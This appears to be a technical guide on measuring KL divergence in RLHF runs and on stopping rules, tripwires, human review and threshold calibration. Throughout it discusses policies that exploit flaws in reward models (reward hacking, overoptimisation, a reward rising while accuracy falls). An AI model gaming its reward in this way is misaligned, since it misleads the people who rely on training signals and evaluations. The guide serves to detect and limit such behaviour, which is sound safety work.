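Libraries differ in what they record. Hugging Face's PPO trainer uses $k_1$ by default and offers $k_3$ as an option. Its manual gives the penalty as `beta * kl.sum(1)`, which sums the per-token values over the response, but describes `objective/kl` only as a mean KL divergence. To check whether `objective/kl` also uses the sum, a developer can divide the size of the logged penalty, `objective/non_score_reward`, by β and see whether the result matches. With the default β of 0.05, a penalty of 0.5 corresponds to 10 nats per response. The default response length is only 53 tokens,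 so a limit on the summed KL that worked with the default settings would be far too tight for long answers.

OpenRLHF, another open-source training library, lists five KL settings in its *Common CLI Options*: a starting coefficient, a target, a horizon, an estimator and a switch that puts the KL in the loss. None of them determines whether the logged value is a sum or an average. The reliable way to check in any library is to save the token probabilities from one batch, calculate both by hand and see which matches the log.

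### Errors in the reading

Some training programs clip each response's log ratio to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces noise but adds an error that more samples do not remove. The mean of the clipped ratios can never exceed $\tau$, so a KL limit above $\tau$ will never stop the run. The earlier policy that produces a one-in-a-billion phrase in half of its responses has a KL of 9.7 nats, but clipping at 5 nats gives an estimate of 2.2 nats.

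Tang and colleagues suggest a formula for choosing $\tau$ in the training objective. With 256 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, it would clip about 37% of responses. That may be a reasonable compromise for training, but the stopping rule should use unclipped values. When clipping affects the measurement, the measured KL levels off while the share of responses at the clipping threshold keeps rising. A cap on response length also leaves out drift, in the text the policy would have written after the cap. When this happens, many responses have exactly the maximum length.

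**Sampling temperature.** Temperature rescales the policy's probabilities, and values below 1 favour the tokens that are already likely. Hugging Face's PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default. In the three-candidate example, this raises the first token's share from 70% to 81%. If the program still scores the samples with the original probabilities, $k_1$ averages 0.184 and $k_3$ averages 0.070, although the true KL is 0.085. If the program also applies the temperature to both models' probabilities, it gets 0.136, which is the KL between two sharper distributions. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, causes a similar mismatch. The usual symptom is that the KL reading jumps when someone changes the sampling settings, even though the weights are the same.

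The KL calculation should include only tokens the policy generated. A tool-using model's transcript also contains search results and program output, which the program should mask along with the prompt. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ on tokens from another source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. The wrong value therefore looks plausible. An unmasked prompt can also lower a per-token average. For example, 500 response tokens at 0.02 nats and 1,500 prompt tokens near zero average about 0.005 nats. The simplest check is to compare the number of tokens in the KL calculation with the number the policy generated. A KL reading that rises and falls with the length of the tool output also suggests that some tokens were not masked.

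**Stale samples.** Many large training systems generate responses while the weights are changing, so a batch may come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues point out that the usual estimators are then biased. For $k_1$ the size of the error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

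Estimating the new policy's KL with samples from the old policy gives a lower value than the old policy's KL, even if the new policy has moved further from the reference. Suppose the old policy's KL from the reference is 20 nats, and the new policy has moved further in the same direction, to a KL of 0.1 nats from the old one. If KL grows with the square of the distance, the new policy's KL from the reference is about 23 nats, but the old samples give an estimate of 19.9.

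Amini and colleagues give a correction that weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Shah and colleagues warn that such weights are very noisy for long responses. It is simpler to pause policy updates and measure KL on freshly generated responses. Comparing that measurement with the one from the training batch shows how much staleness matters.

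**Mismatched programs.** If the policy's probabilities come from the inference program and the reference model's from the training program, the measured KL includes the slight discrepancy between the two programs. An average error of 0.001 nats per token adds 5 nats to the measured KL of a 5,000-token response. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends checking the KL to the original 16-bit sampler first when a model's outputs change after a speed-up.

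Measuring the KL before the first update can catch this error, because the result should be zero if the reference model is a copy of the starting policy. This test can't catch clipping, wrong temperatures, unmasked tokens or stale samples, because they don't change the measured KL when the two models are identical. To test for those, a team can compare the logged KL at a later checkpoint with the exact sum on fresh, correctly masked responses. A mean $k_1$ well below zero is also proof of an error, since the true KL can't be negative. $k_3$ can't be used for this check because it is never negative.

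### How many responses to sample

Suppose the log ratio has a standard deviation of 5 nats across responses. That is a realistic amount: 200 independent tokens like the one in the example would give 5.5 nats. With 256 responses to different prompts, the standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.6 nats on either side of the reading. If the reading is 9.7, the true KL could still be above a limit of 10, and a rule that checks hundreds of times will sometimes stop a run because of sampling error alone. Halving the error takes four times as many responses.

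The calculation changes if several responses share a prompt, because extra responses to the same prompt do not reduce the error that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 nats between prompts and 4 nats between responses to the same prompt, for a combined 5 nats. Using 256 prompts once each still gives a standard error of 0.31 nats, but using 32 prompts eight times each gives 0.59.

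Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their error bounds: when every response costs the same, one response per prompt is best. For long prompts that are expensive to process, they recommend roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of processing a prompt}}{\text{cost of generating a response}} \times \frac{\text{variance within prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts}}}$$

responses per prompt. With the variances above, this reaches two only when processing a prompt costs 2.25 times as much as generating a response.

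Reusing the same prompts for each measurement makes changes during the run easier to see. The average KL on these prompts may differ from the average over all prompts, but most of that difference stays the same between measurements. The standard deviation tends to grow as the policy drifts from the reference model. In the example with normal distributions, it is 5 nats at a KL of 12.5 and 10 nats at a KL of 50. The program should therefore recalculate the standard error from the responses at each measurement.

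### A measurement specification

The prompts used to measure KL should stay out of training and remain the same throughout the run. KL readings from training batches can change because one batch contains more coding questions than another. These readings take almost no extra compute, though, and can still give an early warning between measurements on the fixed prompts.

How often to measure the KL depends on how fast it grows. If it grows with the square of the number of steps, measuring it 20 times at even intervals before it is expected to reach the limit keeps the overshoot to about 10%, since stopping one interval late adds 5% more steps and $1.05^2 \approx 1.10$. With 256 responses per measurement, that takes 5,120 responses, or about 0.3% of the 2 million that Ziegler and colleagues used in a run.

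The mean KL can hide large values on a small share of prompts, so it should be reported with other figures. If the KL is 8 nats on 90% of prompts and 60 nats on the other 10%, the mean is only 13.2 nats. A high KL on a small group of harmful prompts could be missed in the same way. Reporting the mean for each category of prompt makes such differences visible if each category has enough prompts. With a standard deviation of 5 nats, 64 prompts give a standard error of 0.6 nats. Upper quantiles can reveal extreme responses that do not fit any category, although the 99th percentile of 256 responses depends on only the top two or three. A high log ratio on one response may also be due to chance, so more responses to that prompt are needed before concluding that its KL is high.

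The table gives an example for a run that the team expects to reach its limit after about 2,000 rounds. The limit has to come from earlier runs measured with the same settings.

| Item | Example setting |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 256 fixed prompts kept out of training, 64 from each of four categories |
| Responses | One fresh response per prompt from the current weights |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off; the same temperature for both models' probabilities |
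| Length cap | 4,096 tokens, with the share of responses that reach it |
| Tokens included | Only those the policy wrote, including the one that ends the response |
| Estimator | Exact sum at each position, or unclipped $k_1$ with $k_3$ as a check |
| Unit for the limit | Nats per response, averaged over responses |
| Interval | Before the first update, then every 100 rounds |
| Figures to report | Mean and standard error, 90th and 99th percentiles, mean for each category, nats per token and mean length |

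## Choosing what happens when the limit is reached

A developer can respond to rising KL by penalizing it, skipping batches, or ending the updates on one batch early (an inner-loop stop), all of which let training continue. A developer can also use a tripwire, which pauses the run so that someone can inspect the policy, or a hard stop, which ends the run. The "early stopping" option in several popular libraries is an inner-loop stop, so it does not end the run when KL reaches the limit.

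### Fixed penalties

A fixed KL penalty needs no threshold and nobody on call. It makes further drift worthwhile only while each extra nat raises the proxy reward by more than β. Where the drift ends therefore depends on the reward model as well as on β. Suppose the proxy reward rises by $c\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, in line with the nearly straight lines that Bai and colleagues plotted. The penalised reward, $c\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, is then highest at

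$$\mathrm{KL} = \left(\frac{c}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If $c$ were 0.3, those coefficients would lead to a KL of 2.25 and 25 nats, respectively. If $c$ were 0.45, the smaller coefficient would lead to 56 nats. Developers rarely know $c$ before a run, so they can't use β to set a ceiling on KL.

The penalty also discourages useful changes. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe he helped develop for models that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe has no penalty.

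A faulty KL estimate can turn the penalty into a reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives the example of top-k sampling, which picks only from the k most likely tokens. If the policy spreads its probability more evenly, those tokens can become less probable than under the reference model and still be picked, which makes the measured KL negative. With a β of 0.05, a reading of −10 nats adds 0.5 to the reward, and the policy may learn to produce such readings more easily than it learns the task. A negative reading would also keep a KL limit from being reached.

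### Adaptive penalties

An adaptive penalty changes β during the run to steer the KL towards a target. Ziegler and colleagues used one to make runs with different random seeds comparable, with targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Their controller compares the measured KL, $K$, with the target, $K^*$, and clips the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2:

$$e = \max\!\big(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ K/K^* - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta.$$

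With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 steps to double ($\ln 2 / \ln 1.02 \approx 35$) and 116 to grow tenfold. The controller can't guarantee a ceiling, because β rises by only 2% per step however far KL exceeds 7.2 nats.

It works better against slow drift. If it updates once per batch, 35 steps are less than 2% of the roughly 1,950 batches in one of these style runs. When KL grows with the square of the number of steps, 35 more steps at step 1,000 raise KL by about 7%.

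At the start of a run, the controller lowers β by 2% a step while the KL is below 4.8 nats. If the policy takes 100 steps to reach 4.8 nats, β falls to 13% of its starting value and then needs about 100 steps at the maximum rate to recover. The policy can overshoot the target while β recovers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes an alternative to PPO, describes an experiment in which adaptive KL control failed. A PPO run with an adaptive controller and a starting β of 0.05 drifted so far from the reference model that the penalty came to dominate the reward, which began to fall partway through training. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward than the paper's method, but at a much higher KL.

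Some developers have added a KL limit to an adaptive KL controller. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers trained a model to write in several styles at once. They used adaptive KL control with starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, but discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, higher KL went with repetitive reward hacking. Stopping those runs when they reached 20 would have saved the compute they used after that point.

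According to Lambert, most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty, and Hugging Face deleted the adaptive controller when it rewrote its library. OpenRLHF still has settings for a KL target and a horizon. A team that uses a controller should log β alongside the KL, because a working controller keeps the KL steady even as the pressure to drift grows. In the square-root model above, holding the KL constant requires a β proportional to $c$. If β doubles while the KL stays at its target, the same amount of drift now raises the proxy reward twice as much, possibly because the policy has found a flaw in the reward model.

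### Skipping batches

A program can also discard a batch before training on it if the batch's KL to the reference is too high. *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2024) did this while using PPO to train FLAN-T5-Large, a Google language model, to pick out the cause and effect described in a passage and write them in a fixed format. The reward came from a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether such extractions were valid.

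Training on batches with very high KL often made the model's weights infinite or undefined, or caused its output to stop following the format. Skipping every batch with a KL above 2 made training considerably more stable, but it also meant fewer updates, which slowed training and might have left the policy at a local optimum. The researchers thought this worthwhile because reinforcement learning still improved their main results. On the largest dataset, the share of extractions that the classifier labeled valid rose from 64.4% to 68.3%.

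That gain is for reinforcement learning as a whole, since they did not report a comparison with and without skipping. Their limit is also hard to transfer because they generated responses with a form of beam search, which favours likely text, so their measured KL may differ from the policy's true KL.

Skipping suits runs where only a few batches are extreme. It works badly once the policy's average KL has reached the limit. If that average is one standard error above the limit, about 84% of batches exceed it, and at two standard errors about 98% do. The program discards those batches along with any KL penalty they contain, so the penalty can't pull the policy back. The run keeps generating responses, but almost none of them are used to update the policy. Skipping also biases training toward batches whose prompts happen to show little drift. The program should therefore log the share of skipped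 batches and pause the run if that share stays high.

### Inner-loop stops and `target_kl`

PPO often makes several updates on the same data, and each one can move the policy further from the version that generated the batch. An inner-loop stop ends these updates once the policy has moved too far, and training continues with a new batch.

In Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library for reinforcement learning, reaching the KL limit stops policy updates on the current batch but doesn't end the run. The documentation page, OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, calls this "early stopping based on approximate KL". In OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, the program estimates the KL between the policy that collected the batch and the current one by averaging the old log-probability minus the new one over the actions in the batch. If the estimate exceeds 1.5 times the `target_kl`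 setting, the program skips the remaining policy updates on that batch. It still updates the value network, which predicts future rewards, then collects the next batch.

Stable-Baselines3, another general reinforcement learning library, also compares the policy that collected the batch with the current policy. Its *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* uses the $k_3$ estimator and the same multiplier of 1.5. According to the code comments, clipping alone does not prevent large updates. When the estimate passes the threshold, the program prints "Early stopping", but it ends only the updates on the current batch.

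Older versions of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, had both an `early_stopping` switch and a `target_kl` setting. According to a copy of the settings in Hugging Face's *ppo config*, the switch stops "the PPO optimization loop" when KL exceeds `target_kl` "by over 50%". It isn't clear from the descriptions which KL the program compares, but the reference to PPO's optimisation loop suggests an inner-loop stop like the others. A team that still uses one of these versions can check by setting `target_kl` to a tiny value in a short test. If it is an inner-loop stop, the run will continue with fewer updates per batch.

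| Library | KL that the setting compares | Default | Acts above | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning Up | Current policy and the policy that collected the batch | 0.01 | 0.015 | Training continues with the next batch |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Current policy and the policy that collected the batch | No limit | 1.5 × `target_kl` | Training continues with the next batch |
| Older TRL | Not specified in the settings | Switched off; `target_kl` is 1 | 1.5, if switched on | Ends the PPO optimisation loop early |

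A developer who confuses these settings with a run-level limit can lose the protection entirely. Suppose they set `target_kl` to 10 in a program that works like Stable-Baselines3, intending to end the run at 10 nats from the reference model. The program will instead end a batch's updates if the policy moves 15 nats per token from where it was when the batch began, which practically never happens.

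Even a correctly set inner-loop stop allows a lot of drift. If each token counts as an action, 0.015 nats per token is 7.5 nats over a 500-token response, and the policy can move that far again on the next batch. The program also doesn't undo the update that crossed the threshold. An inner-loop stop helps keep individual updates stable, but it doesn't replace a limit on the KL to the reference.

### Tripwires

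When the KL to the reference exceeds a tripwire limit, the program stops updating the policy, saves its state and alerts a reviewer, who examines the policy's responses and decides whether to continue the run. This suits a limit the team is unsure about, since the KL alone does not show whether the policy has become better or worse.

The program should pause the run when the limit is reached, without waiting for anyone to respond to the alert. An alert alone would not have stopped the run that Ziegler and colleagues lost overnight to a coding error. For the same reason, the run should stay paused if the reviewer does not reply.

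The main drawback of pausing is idle hardware. A run on 64 accelerators that pauses for an eight-hour night wastes 512 accelerator-hours unless another job can use the machines. A less visible problem is that if the limit triggers pauses too often, reviewers get used to approving the run without looking closely.

A paused run can resume properly only if the checkpoint includes the optimiser's internal state as well as the policy's weights, and the current β if the penalty is adaptive. OpenRLHF saves resumable checkpoints separately from the exported model and warns that training progress can't be recovered if a user turns off resumable checkpoints.

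### Hard stops and checkpoints

A hard stop ends the run automatically, and the team goes back to an earlier checkpoint. It suits a very high KL, which Lambert notes usually means a bug or a broken model. It also keeps the team from continuing just because the proxy reward is still rising, as it usually is when the KL crosses the limit.

A hard stop can end a run that was still improving. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds, the lost improvement is modest when the limit is somewhat below the peak, but larger when it is far below.

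How much progress the team loses also depends on how often the program saves checkpoints. Hugging Face's PPO trainer saves one every 500 steps by default. Suppose the KL grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches the limit just before step 2,000. The latest checkpoint is then from step 1,500, when the KL was about 56% of the limit. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the latest would be from step 1,900, when the KL was about 90% of the limit.

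Saving frequently doesn't help if the program deletes the checkpoint the team needs. OpenRLHF lets users cap the number of checkpoints or their total size. A program that saves every 100 steps and keeps only the three most recent checkpoints has nothing from more than about 300 steps ago. The checkpoint the team would return to should be exempt from deletion. It should not be chosen by proxy reward, because the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward may be the most overoptimised.

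The team can use the earlier checkpoint as the final model or resume training from it. Resuming with the same settings would probably lead to the same drift, so the team needs to change something first, such as the reward model, the learning rate or β. As with reference resets, the team should keep measuring KL from the original reference model. If it measured from the checkpoint instead, the resumed run could drift by the full amount again.

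### A two-level rule

A tripwire at a lower KL limit works well with a hard stop at a higher one. A reviewer can approve useful drift past the lower limit, but only up to the higher one. If the KL jumps past both limits between two measurements, the hard stop ends the run without waiting for a review.

```text
last_good = save(policy, optimiser_state, beta)

for step in 1 to max_steps:
    train_on_one_batch(policy)

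    if step is a multiple of 100:
        kl = measure_kl(policy, reference)    # nats per response
        checkpoint = save(policy, optimiser_state, beta)

        if kl is not a finite number or kl > hard_stop:
            end_run(return_to = last_good)

        if kl > tripwire:
            decision = pause_and_wait_for(reviewer)
            if decision is "end":
                end_run(return_to = last_good)
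            tripwire = decision.new_tripwire    # between kl and hard_stop

        last_good = checkpoint
```

The program checks that the KL is finite because a collapsed policy can make it undefined (NaN). In most programming languages, a comparison such as `kl > hard_stop` is false when `kl` is NaN, so without this check the run would continue with broken weights like those in da Silva and colleagues' collapsed models.

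If the reviewer approves the run, the program needs a higher tripwire, because the KL is still above the old one and would trigger another pause at the next measurement. The approved checkpoint becomes the one to return to. The program never deletes `last_good`, and it tests the hard stop first so that a reviewer can't approve a policy whose KL has already exceeded it.

The hard stop needs to be far enough above the tripwire for the review to be useful. If the KL grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches the tripwire at step 2,000, a hard stop at twice that KL comes at about step 2,830. Measuring every 100 steps gives eight readings in between. A hard stop only 10% above the tripwire would come at about step 2,100, so a run approved to continue would have at most about 100 steps left.

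Rules about how early the limits can take effect, or how many high readings are needed to trigger them, would go just before the comparisons. The check that the measured value is finite should apply from the first measurement.

### Who can override the rule

Pausing a run should be easier than resuming it. Anyone involved should be able to pause it, as with the Andon cord that Ziegler and colleagues suggested, because a mistaken pause only delays the run. Only a named reviewer, or a deputy on nights and holidays, should be able to approve resuming it. The reviewer should understand the task well enough to judge the responses, and should preferably not be the person responsible for finishing the run on time. For each approval, the reviewer should record the evidence, the new tripwire and their name.

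Nobody should be able to override the hard stop during the run. If the team later concludes that the limit was too low, it can start a new run from a saved checkpoint, with a new limit and a written reason for the change. If the stop was caused by a measurement error, such as a changed sampling temperature that raised the KL reading, the team can correct the error, measure the saved policy again and resume if the true KL is below the limit. Someone other than the person running the training should confirm the error, because a faulty measurement is the most convenient explanation for exceeding the limit.

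The team should write down both limits before the run starts. After a crossing, the team has already spent compute on the run and can see reward rising, so it may be tempted to keep raising the limit slightly. The written plan must also specify the estimator, the unit, the prompts and the reference model, because changing these can loosen the limit even if the number stays the same. For example, a limit of 20 is much looser in nats per token than in nats per response.

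## Setting the threshold

A KL limit should be somewhat lower than the KL at which the gold reward peaks. The peak depends on the model, the reward and the task, so a team has to find it with its own pilot run. Published limits are poor substitutes because they use different units and few are based on experiments.

### Published limits

Hugging Face's older guidance for TRL was to keep the KL "between 0 and 10". It gives no unit, but the range only makes sense in nats per response. At 10 nats per token, a typical token would be 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The guidance is for PPO with a learned reward model. It suggests training on responses of at most 32 tokens, and 10 nats spread over 32 tokens is about 0.3 nats per token.

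Verma suggests a "maximum KL around 0.5" for runs in which a program checks the answers, but also gives no unit. The unit is probably nats per token, which the book uses in a different check that compares two inference programs. A limit of 0.5 nats for a whole response would end most runs almost immediately. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately steered their runs to 6 and 10 nats. Verma calls 0.5 a starting point, tells readers to measure their own, and cites no experiment for it.

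The third number does come from an experiment. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model forgets when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and a Mistral model to be safe, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and trained either all the weights or a small set of added ones. Most of these runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the model before fine-tuning.

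Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL grew, though larger models kept more of their scores. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. To prevent this kind of forgetting, a team would need a limit well below 0.3. The result is also weak evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers measured the loss of earlier training, not the exploitation of a reward model.

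| Source | Limit | Unit | Model | Task | Basis | Total for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0 to 10 | Nats per response (inferred) | None specified | PPO with a learned reward | Rule of thumb | 10 nats |
| Verma | About 0.5 | Nats per token (inferred) | None specified | Program-checked rewards | Rule of thumb | 250 nats |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 0.3 | Nats per token | Qwen2.5 (3B to 32B) and Mistral | Fine-tuning on mathematics after safety training | Experiment; helpfulness nearly collapsed around this value | 150 nats |

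On a 500-token response, the limit of 0.3 nats per token allows 150 nats of drift, 15 times as much as the limit of 10 nats per response. Neither is a safe default. Many reward models stop being reliable far below 150 nats, and models have learned harmful behaviour within limits of 10 and 20 nats.

### Why a limit for one model can fail on another

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The models had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to know whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. The bonus raises the reward for responses that the policy itself considers improbable:

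$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\eta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. The reference model does not appear in this formula, so nothing in it pulls a drifting policy back. The researchers still measured the KL to the reference, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the policy's summaries against reference summaries from the dataset.

At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably while their KL rose roughly linearly. The 2.8B model reached similar KL values but overoptimised severely. It did not beat its starting supervised model at any of the six bonus sizes, even at half the learning rate.

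A KL limit loose enough to let the 1B and 6.9B runs finish would not have protected the 2.8B run. Testing more than one size might not have revealed the problem, because a team that calibrated the limit on the 1B model and confirmed it on the 6.9B model would have had good reason to trust it at 2.8B.

The researchers ran each configuration with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that run-to-run variation could partly explain the odd pattern across sizes. The failure itself occurred with all six bonus sizes, so an unlucky training run is a less likely explanation for it. However, those runs presumably shared a starting model and a reward model, so a flaw in either would have affected all of them.

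When the researchers reversed the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded probable responses, the 1B model trained stably even at the higher learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but the 2.8B model still showed no stable improvement at any setting. An ordinary KL penalty worked for the 2.8B model at the same rate. These results, too, would be consistent with the 2.8B model's gold reward peaking at an unusually low KL, although the researchers did not measure the peak.

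Gao and colleagues found that their two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL, which seems to contradict Çağatan and Akgün's result. Gao and colleagues trained both policies against the same reward model, in one comparison with 12 million parameters and in another with 3 billion. Çağatan and Akgün built each reward model from the supervised policy of the same size, so the reward model changed along with the policy. The two results can both hold if the reward model matters more than policy size.

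Reward-model size alone does not explain the Pythia results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, overoptimisation became steadily less severe as the reward model grew, so the 2.8B model should have done better than the 1B model. The difference must come from something particular to the 2.8B models or from chance. The entropy bonus may also have contributed, because it rewards unlikely text as well as text that the reward model scores highly.

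A team can save money by piloting with a smaller policy, but the pilot should use the same reward model and training method as the full run. The team should then check at least two or three checkpoints of the full-size policy before relying on the KL limit.

### Running the pilot

The pilot should use the same reward, prompts, penalty, learning rate and length cap as the real run, with the stopping rule switched off. It has to continue until the gold reward has clearly fallen, because readings taken only while the reward is rising give little information about where it will peak. If the KL grows with the square of the number of steps, a pilot that continues to four times the KL at which the gold reward peaks takes about 2.8 times as many steps as a run that stops at half that KL.

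The program should save a checkpoint whenever the KL doubles, for example at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 nats. Evenly spaced steps would put most of the checkpoints at high KL, where the gold reward may already have fallen. These seven checkpoints cover the whole range, and the KL of the best one should be within a factor of two of the KL at which the gold reward peaks.

A judge then scores each checkpoint and the starting policy on the same held-out prompts. This judge has to differ from the judge or reward model that supplies the training reward, which would give high scores to responses that exploit it. Rewards from programmatic checks also need a separate evaluation. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If the independent judge is a language model, people should check a sample of its verdicts, including some on the checkpoints that have drifted furthest,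 because a judge that shares the reward model's errors would put the peak at too high a KL.

Many judges compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Their win rates against the starting policy can be converted into approximate gains with the formula that reward models use for preferences:

$$R = \ln \frac{w}{1-w},$$

where $w$ is the checkpoint's win rate. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a gain of 1.0, and 77% to a gain of 1.2.

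The judge needs enough prompts to tell neighbouring checkpoints apart. One of Verma's search agents peaked at 66.7% on an evaluation of about 36 questions, but scored 44.0% on TriviaQA in the later 500-question evaluation. Verma also recommends at least three random seeds for any reported result, as a minimum check. A team that can't run three pilots could run two and use the lower peak.

### Fitting the curve

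The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, becomes a straight line when both sides are divided by $d$:

$$\frac{R}{d} = \alpha - \beta \ln d.$$

A plot of $R/d$ against $\ln d$ quickly shows whether the formula fits the pilot data. If the points curve away from a straight line, the team should ignore the fit and work from the best-scoring checkpoint. It is better to fit $R$ than $R/d$ by least squares, because dividing by $d$ changes how much weight each reading gets. It is also better to leave out checkpoints below about 1 nat, since the formula probably fails near zero.

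Here is an invented example. Suppose the judge measures a gain of 1.0 at 4 nats and 1.2 at 16 nats, so that $d$ is 2 and 4. The two equations are

$$0.5 = \alpha - \beta \ln 2, \qquad 0.3 = \alpha - \beta \ln 4.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $0.2 = \beta \ln 2$. Therefore $\beta = 0.289$ and $\alpha = 0.70$, and the peak is at

$$\mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)} \approx 17 \text{ nats}.$$

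Half the peak KL is about 9 nats, where the run would keep about 95% of the peak gain. The fitted curve also predicts the gain at other checkpoints:

| KL (nats) | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.00 |

Two readings always fit the formula exactly, so they can't be used to test it. Relying on only two also makes the estimate very sensitive to noise. A second reading of 1.15 would put the peak at about 14 nats, while 1.25 would put it at about 22. Those readings correspond to win rates of about 76% and 78%. Measuring a win rate near 77% precisely enough to stay within this range, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,600 comparisons.

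A reading well past the peak helps much more than a more precise reading near it. Suppose the pilot continues to 64 nats and the judge measures a gain of 0.8, as the curve predicts. An error of 0.05 in any one of the three readings would then leave the fitted peak between about 16 and 18 nats. A result far from 0.8 would be just as useful, because it would show that the formula does not fit this run.

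With a limit of 9 nats, the remaining uncertainty about the peak has only a small effect. The run would keep about 98% of the peak gain if the true peak were at 14 nats and about 93% if it were at 22. Under the two-level rule, 9 nats would be the tripwire, and the hard stop, at twice that KL, would be 18 nats, almost exactly at the estimated peak. A reviewer could then approve drift up to the point where further training is expected to do harm.

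In some pilots, the gold reward has not peaked by the last checkpoint. It rose throughout Fu and colleagues' run with Qwen3-4B-Base, for example. The limit should then be no higher than the largest KL at which the judge confirmed an improvement, even if the fitted curve peaks at a much higher KL. If the gold reward instead falls from the beginning, as it may have done in the 2.8B Pythia runs, no KL limit will produce a better model than the starting policy, and the team needs to change the reward or the training method before setting a limit.

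### When to calibrate again

A new reward model needs a new pilot, because even a modest improvement can move the peak by a factor of four or more. Changing an AI judge's instructions also calls for a new pilot, because it affects which responses score well. A new starting model changes the reference for measuring KL, even if it has the same size and architecture as the old one.

A different mix of prompts can shift the peak even if the models don't change. Suppose the policy's mean KL from the reference model is 5 nats on general questions and 30 nats on coding questions. If 10% of the prompts are coding questions, the overall mean is 7.5 nats, which is within a 9-nat limit. If 50% are, the same policy has a mean of 17.5 nats and exceeds the limit.

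A KL limit chosen for one response length is hard to adjust for another. If training changes the style of every sentence, the KL grows roughly in proportion to length, and the limit should too. If training mainly changes one early decision, such as whether to answer a request at all, the KL barely depends on length. Most runs probably do some of both, so multiplying the old limit by the ratio of the lengths can make it far too loose for longer responses.

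For a small change, a team can start with a check that takes less compute than a full pilot. It trains the new policy to the old KL limit and then to twice that limit, and has the independent judge score both checkpoints. If the first checkpoint scores higher than the starting policy, and the second scores the same as the first or slightly higher, the old limit is probably still reasonable. If the second scores lower than the first, the peak could be on either side of the old limit, and the team needs more checkpoints below it.

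### Setting a limit without a gold judge

Sometimes no judge is reliable enough to score the checkpoints, for instance when judging the answers requires expertise that neither the labellers nor the available models have. Experts can still detect serious harm in a small amount of time. With 200 comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting policy, a 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points on either side of a win rate near 50%. This is too imprecise to locate a peak but precise enough to identify a checkpoint that wins only 35% of the time. The limit could then be half the lowest KL at which the experts found clear harm.

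Another option is to also score the policy with a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did. The KL at which the two scores diverge gives an upper bound for the limit, though it may be far too high if both models make the same mistakes.

A team with a history of similar runs can also base the limit on the KL of the healthy ones. Verma's list of checks that a checkpoint must pass before release includes a KL ceiling calibrated from stable runs. A smooth reward curve is not enough to call a run healthy. Its model should also have passed evaluations that played no part in training, or have worked well in use.

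Suppose, again as an invented example, that eight healthy runs ended at 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 12 nats. The simplest rule sets the limit at the highest of them, 12. If the next run is healthy and resembles the earlier ones, the chance that it ends above all $n$ of them is

$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

or about 11% for eight runs. Getting this rate of false alarms down to 5% takes 19 runs. The mean plus two standard deviations gives a similar limit, 12.4 nats, but the standard deviation of eight values is itself uncertain, and KL values are often skewed by a few high ones.

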